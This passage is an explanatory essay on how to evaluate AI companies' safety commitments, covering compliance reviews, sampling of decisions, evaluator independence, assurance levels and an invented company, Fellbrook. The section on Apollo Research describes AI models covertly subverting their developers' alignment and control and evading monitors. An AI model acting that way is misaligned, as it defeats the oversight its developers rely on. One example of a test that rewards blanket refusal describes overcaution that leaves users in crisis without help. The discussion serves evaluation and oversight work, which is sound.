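A more precise method is to break each commitment into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures. In one of the paper's examples, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) accurate after a model's release. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random set of controls and answers yes or no for each. The company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls before the review, so the company could choose easy ones. It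 could also hold every meeting and still miss that the safety case was out of date.

The third method grades how well developed a process is, on a scale from one to five. If a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous thresholds, it gets a one for making few or no forecasts and a three for making them consistently and using them in its decisions. It gets a five if the forecasts are consistently excellent and the reviewer can recalculate their accuracy. This method gives credit for gradual improvement, but it is expensive, and companies rarely use it for compliance.

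None of these methods can make up for wording that commits the company to nothing, such as Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on its models. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies instead state which conditions would trigger consultation.

### Checking whether the company complied

A compliance review takes the framework as given. A separate review, which Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review, assesses whether the framework is good enough.

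A compliance review can draw on four kinds of evidence. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, describe how it does so in practice. Operational sources include staff interviews and observation of meetings, and technical sources include system logs, test results and the models themselves.

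Each kind of evidence can expose a problem that the others miss. If a framework requires a safety officer to approve every release, a reviewer could learn from the organisation chart that the officer exists, and from an email that she approved a particular model. In an interview, the officer might say that she had twenty minutes to read the test results. The system logs might show that the model had gone live the day before she approved it.

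Homewood and colleagues suggest three versions of a review, and leave companies to choose between them:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with subject experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
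| Method | Grade the framework as written | A small set of controls | A full set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect on the company's plans | None | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

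Few potential reviewers have the right mix of skills. The big accounting firms have long experience with compliance work and confidentiality but know little about advanced AI. Firms like METR and Apollo Research know AI well but had never done a compliance review when the paper came out in 2025. A law firm could also do the job, and attorney-client privilege might protect its findings from disclosure. That appeals to a company worried about lawsuits, but it means the public might never see the findings.

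The minimalist version could still help a company's directors notice that a required committee never met. Outsiders learn almost nothing from it, because the reviewer looks only at high-level documents and the company announces only that a review took place. A company that says an outside reviewer has examined its compliance should also say which of these versions it commissioned.

### How many decisions to check

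A reviewer rarely has time to examine every decision, so she takes a sample. Suppose a company made 200 release decisions in a year and 10 of them broke its framework. The first decision she picks at random has a 190 in 200 chance of being sound. If it is sound, the next has a 189 in 199 chance, and so on. Multiplying the first 30 of these fractions gives about a 19% chance that a random sample of 30 contains no violations, so she has about an 81% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, she has to check 51 decisions.

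Rare violations are much harder to find. If only two of the 200 decisions broke the framework, a sample of 51 would include at least one of them only 45% of the time, and a reviewer would have to check 155 to reach 95%. But one untested release of a very capable model could matter more than ten late reports. A sensible reviewer would therefore examine every decision about the most capable models and sample the rest.

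A sample the company picks can't support such figures, because the company could hand over 51 of the 190 sound decisions and the reviewer would find nothing wrong however carefully she read them. A random sample can also mislead if the list it comes from is incomplete, so she should compare the list with a separate record, such as logs of which models ran on the company's computers.

### Testing whether the risk fell

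A company may run every test it promised and still have poorly designed tests. In November 2026 Anthropic published advice on test design. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". For example, if a test counts how often a model refuses to discuss suicide, a model that always refuses would get a perfect score but fail to direct a user in crisis to help. Scores can also change when the test's designers switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

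Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo describes its principles as a minimal starting point and is mainly concerned with models that covertly work against their developers. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. Subversion here means that a model tries to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors.

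- Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- The company would detect subversive reasoning.

Apollo is now assessing nearly the same four claims at OpenAI, but in the version quoted by thezvi, the last one is that such reasoning "would be detectable". That may just be looser wording, but it is a weaker claim, because reasoning can be detectable even if nobody is monitoring it.

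With claims this specific, an evaluator knows what to look for, and one clear case of attempted subversion would disprove the claim that it never happened. Confirming that claim is harder because the evidence depends on how reliably the monitors catch attempts. If a model made three attempts and the monitors had an independent 90% chance of catching each one, they would miss all three only 0.1% of the time. With a 30% chance, they would miss all three about 34% of the time. The chances might also not be independent, because a model that was good at hiding might evade the monitors every time for the same reason. An evaluator therefore has to test the monitors before treating a lack of detections as evidence that the model made no attempts.

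Even if all four claims were true, the model could still help a user make a weapon, since that needn't involve subverting anyone. An evaluator would have to test other claims for other dangers, and would also have to test more than the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere it uses the model.

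To show that a safeguard reduced a risk, an evaluator also needs to compare the risk with and without it. If attackers rarely succeed against a protected model, they might have succeeded just as rarely against the same model without protection.

### Would the company have done it anyway?

To establish additionality, an evaluation has to compare what the company did with what it would have done without the commitment, which nobody can observe directly. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for Federal Program Evaluation* (2017) reports that Howard Rolston, who helped to organise the workshop it describes, complained that people who track an organisation's performance often claim to have caused an improvement without saying what would have happened otherwise. A company does much the same when it lists its safety achievements under the heading of its framework.

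The best evidence would come from a decision where safety and profit conflicted. Records from the time might show that the sales team wanted to launch, that somebody invoked the framework, and that the company waited. Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic's policy led it to strengthen its defences against jailbreaks is evidence of this kind, though it would be stronger with supporting internal messages. If a company can't produce a case where its framework changed a decision, either its promises have never conflicted with its interests or it broke them when they did.

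Comparing companies that adopted a framework with those that didn't can also help. Suppose that companies delayed 10% of their releases for safety reasons before any of them had a framework. Afterwards, the adopters delayed 25% and the other companies delayed 20%. Delays became more common in both groups, perhaps because the models were becoming more dangerous or customers more cautious. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the frameworks would explain at most about 5 points of the adopters' 15-point increase. With only a dozen or so companies to compare, that assumption is hard to test, and one unusual company could produce the whole difference.

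Besides commercial motives, an accident, a protest or a law may explain why a company did what it promised. In California, an evaluator now has to separate the effect of a promise from the effect of the state's fines.

Whether a company installed a safeguard for profit or on principle matters, even if the safeguard works equally well either way. A company that tests its models only because its customers insist on it has no reason to test a model that it uses only internally.

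### Could the evaluator have reported the opposite?

A favorable report is informative only if a company that broke its commitments would probably have received an unfavorable one. Suppose half of all companies comply with their safety frameworks. An evaluator who risks nothing by reporting violations clears 95% of the companies that comply and mistakenly clears 20% of those that don't. If she clears a company, the chance that it complied is about 83%. Another evaluator, afraid of losing access, clears 99% of the companies that comply and 80% of those that don't. Her favorable report raises the chance only from 50% to about 55%, even though it might be identical to the first evaluator's.

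The evaluator's contract is the first thing to read, but terms that rule out a veto, such as METR's at Anthropic, don't remove every pressure on the evaluator. The Gujarat experiment showed that it also matters who chooses and pays the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie add that assessors may own shares in a company they examine or hope to work there.

A record of unfavourable reports is better evidence of an evaluator's independence than any contract clause, especially if the evaluator kept its access and funding afterwards. An evaluator that has published only favourable reports may have had clients that deserved them, so an outsider would need to see some of its work checked by someone else before drawing a conclusion.

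The same question applies to any safety body whose research a company cites as proof that its safeguards work.

### Levels of assurance

Two evaluators can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence, so readers need to know how thorough each evaluation was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, they examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally and how it makes decisions about safety. At the highest level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

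The lowest level matched the best existing work when the paper came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The second level involves more private information and a broader look at the company. METR's arrangement with Anthropic has since moved roughly in that direction. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and no auditor can currently promise that an AI company hasn't hidden something serious.

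The levels describe how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is. One company could receive a very thorough audit that found it was dangerous, while another received a shallow audit that found no problems. An advertisement that mentioned only the level would therefore be misleading.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. An audit result can become misleading within days if the company changes a model or the software around it. They suggest occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and continuous automatic checks of things that change quickly, with extra reviews after a major release or accident. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies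 adopted the proposal.

### An invented company

The company Fellbrook and every figure about it are invented. Fellbrook sells AI models to businesses through its own cloud service and has made three promises. First, its safety framework says it will test every model for hacking ability before releasing it or using it internally, and won't release a model whose hacking ability exceeds a set threshold until its safeguards stop at least 90% of attacks by an outside team. Second, it is giving a university $30 million over five years for a safety institute with "full academic freedom". Third, it has pledged to "open our best models to researchers everywhere".

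**Is each promise checkable?** The framework is checkable because it names a test, a threshold and a result. The evaluator can use bank records to check the payments to the institute, and the grant agreement to check the institute's freedom. The open-access pledge has no date or price and doesn't define "open", so the evaluator says in her report that she couldn't assess it. She instead assesses the narrower offer on Fellbrook's application page of free accounts for 500 university researchers a year.

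**Did Fellbrook keep them?** It made 200 release decisions last year, counting internal ones. The evaluator picks 51 at random and finds three, all for internal use, where nobody ran the hacking test. Her best estimate for the whole year is about 12 violations (3 ÷ 51 × 200), though the true number could easily be several higher or lower. Fellbrook paid the institute $6 million in the first year, as promised, and opened all 500 accounts.

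**Did keeping them reduce the risk?** An outside team attacks Fellbrook's most capable model 100 times with the safeguards on and succeeds 9 times, so the safeguards meet the 90% target. The evaluator also has the team repeat the attacks with the safeguards off, and 60 succeed, so 40 would have failed anyway. The safeguards cut successful attacks from 60 to 9, or by 85%. The benefit to potential victims may be smaller still. If attackers can switch to a rival's open-weight model and succeed 50 times in 100, Fellbrook's safeguards lower their success rate only from 60% to 50%.

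The institute has developed a new way to monitor AI agents. When the evaluator plants 100 simulated attacks, Fellbrook's old monitors catch 40 and the new ones 70, so the research has had a measurable effect. Fellbrook says that researchers with free accounts reported 14 security flaws and that it fixed 11. The fixes probably helped, but nobody has measured how much.

**Would Fellbrook have done it for commercial reasons alone?** Its largest customers already require a hacking test in their contracts, so even without a framework it would probably have tested the models it sells. But no customer asked it to test the models it uses internally, so those tests are better evidence that the framework made a difference, even though Fellbrook skipped some of them. The strongest evidence is a six-week delay to one launch, which cost about $40 million in sales. According to minutes from the time, the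 head of sales wanted to go ahead and the chief executive refused because the safeguards were still below 90%.

The other promises look worse. Fellbrook had been giving the same university $5 million a year for AI research and ended that grant when the institute opened, so the promise added only $1 million a year. Fellbrook's marketing department had already budgeted for the 500 accounts, to win future customers, before anyone wrote the open-access pledge.

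**Were the people reporting this free to report the opposite?** The evaluator was free to do so because her fee came from a pooled fund and Fellbrook couldn't veto her report. The institute can publish what it likes, but one Fellbrook executive will decide whether to renew its grant. It has published nothing unfavourable so far, which may or may not be because of the grant. Researchers with free accounts need Fellbrook's permission to publish security flaws, so the evaluator has only Fellbrook's word for the figure of 14 unless she asks the researchers privately.

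The evaluator should report on each promise separately, because a single grade for Fellbrook would hide most of these findings. A bank that buys Fellbrook's models would care most about the results of the attacks, while an official deciding whether to accept voluntary promises in place of a law would care more about the six-week delay and the untested internal models. The evaluator's finding on the safeguards should lapse when Fellbrook releases its next model.

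### Cost, secrecy, poor tests and false assurance

Compliance reviews cost fees and take up managers' and lawyers' time, and Homewood and colleagues accept that small companies may be unable to afford them. Testing AI agents is also becoming more expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several agents on one set of hacking exercises cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits, not counting the engineers' work. These sums are small for a large developer. A thorough review costing $5 million would be 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year, but 1% for a company earning $500 million. Sampling reduces the work, since checking 51 decisions takes about a quarter of the effort of checking 200. A company can also save the reviewer time by first doing its own review and fixing what it finds.

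Letting outsiders in can also lead to leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers all kinds of outside firms, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers cause leaks. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. To reduce the risk, companies can log every file a reviewer opens, split the work so that nobody sees everything, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Some risk remains, which is a good reason to give a reviewer only what she needs for the claim she is checking.

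The objection that nobody yet knows how to measure AI safety well is harder to answer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to draw conclusions from test results about settings other than the one tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic also warned in its November paper that single-question tests may miss how a model behaves over a longer conversation, in which a user can gradually work up to a harmful request.

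This objection is strong against confident statements about how much a safeguard reduced a risk, but much weaker against the rest of an evaluation. A reviewer doesn't need to know how good the tests were to find out whether a company ran the ones it promised, delayed a launch, or blocked an unwelcome report. Even while the science is young, rough tests can show that a safeguard fails, as when an outside team gets past it in an afternoon.

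Evaluations could also do harm by making people trust a company too much. The UK AI Security Institute said in an early statement that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe, though it thought they could verify companies' claims and encourage better practice. More recently, Redwood Research published an argument that tests of whether models behave as intended are less reliable than AI developers claim. One of its examples is Anthropic's conclusion that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, though Anthropic was only "moderately confident" of this.

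Evaluators can limit false assurance by stating which claims they tested, how much they had to take on trust, what they couldn't check and when the finding expires. But a sales team may shorten "complied in 48 of the 51 decisions we sampled" to "passed an independent safety review". The more ambitious version of a compliance review makes this easy, because the public learns only the overall result. An evaluator could write a short public statement and require the company to quote it in full or not mention the review. If the company then advertised that it had passed, the evaluator could publicly correct the claim.
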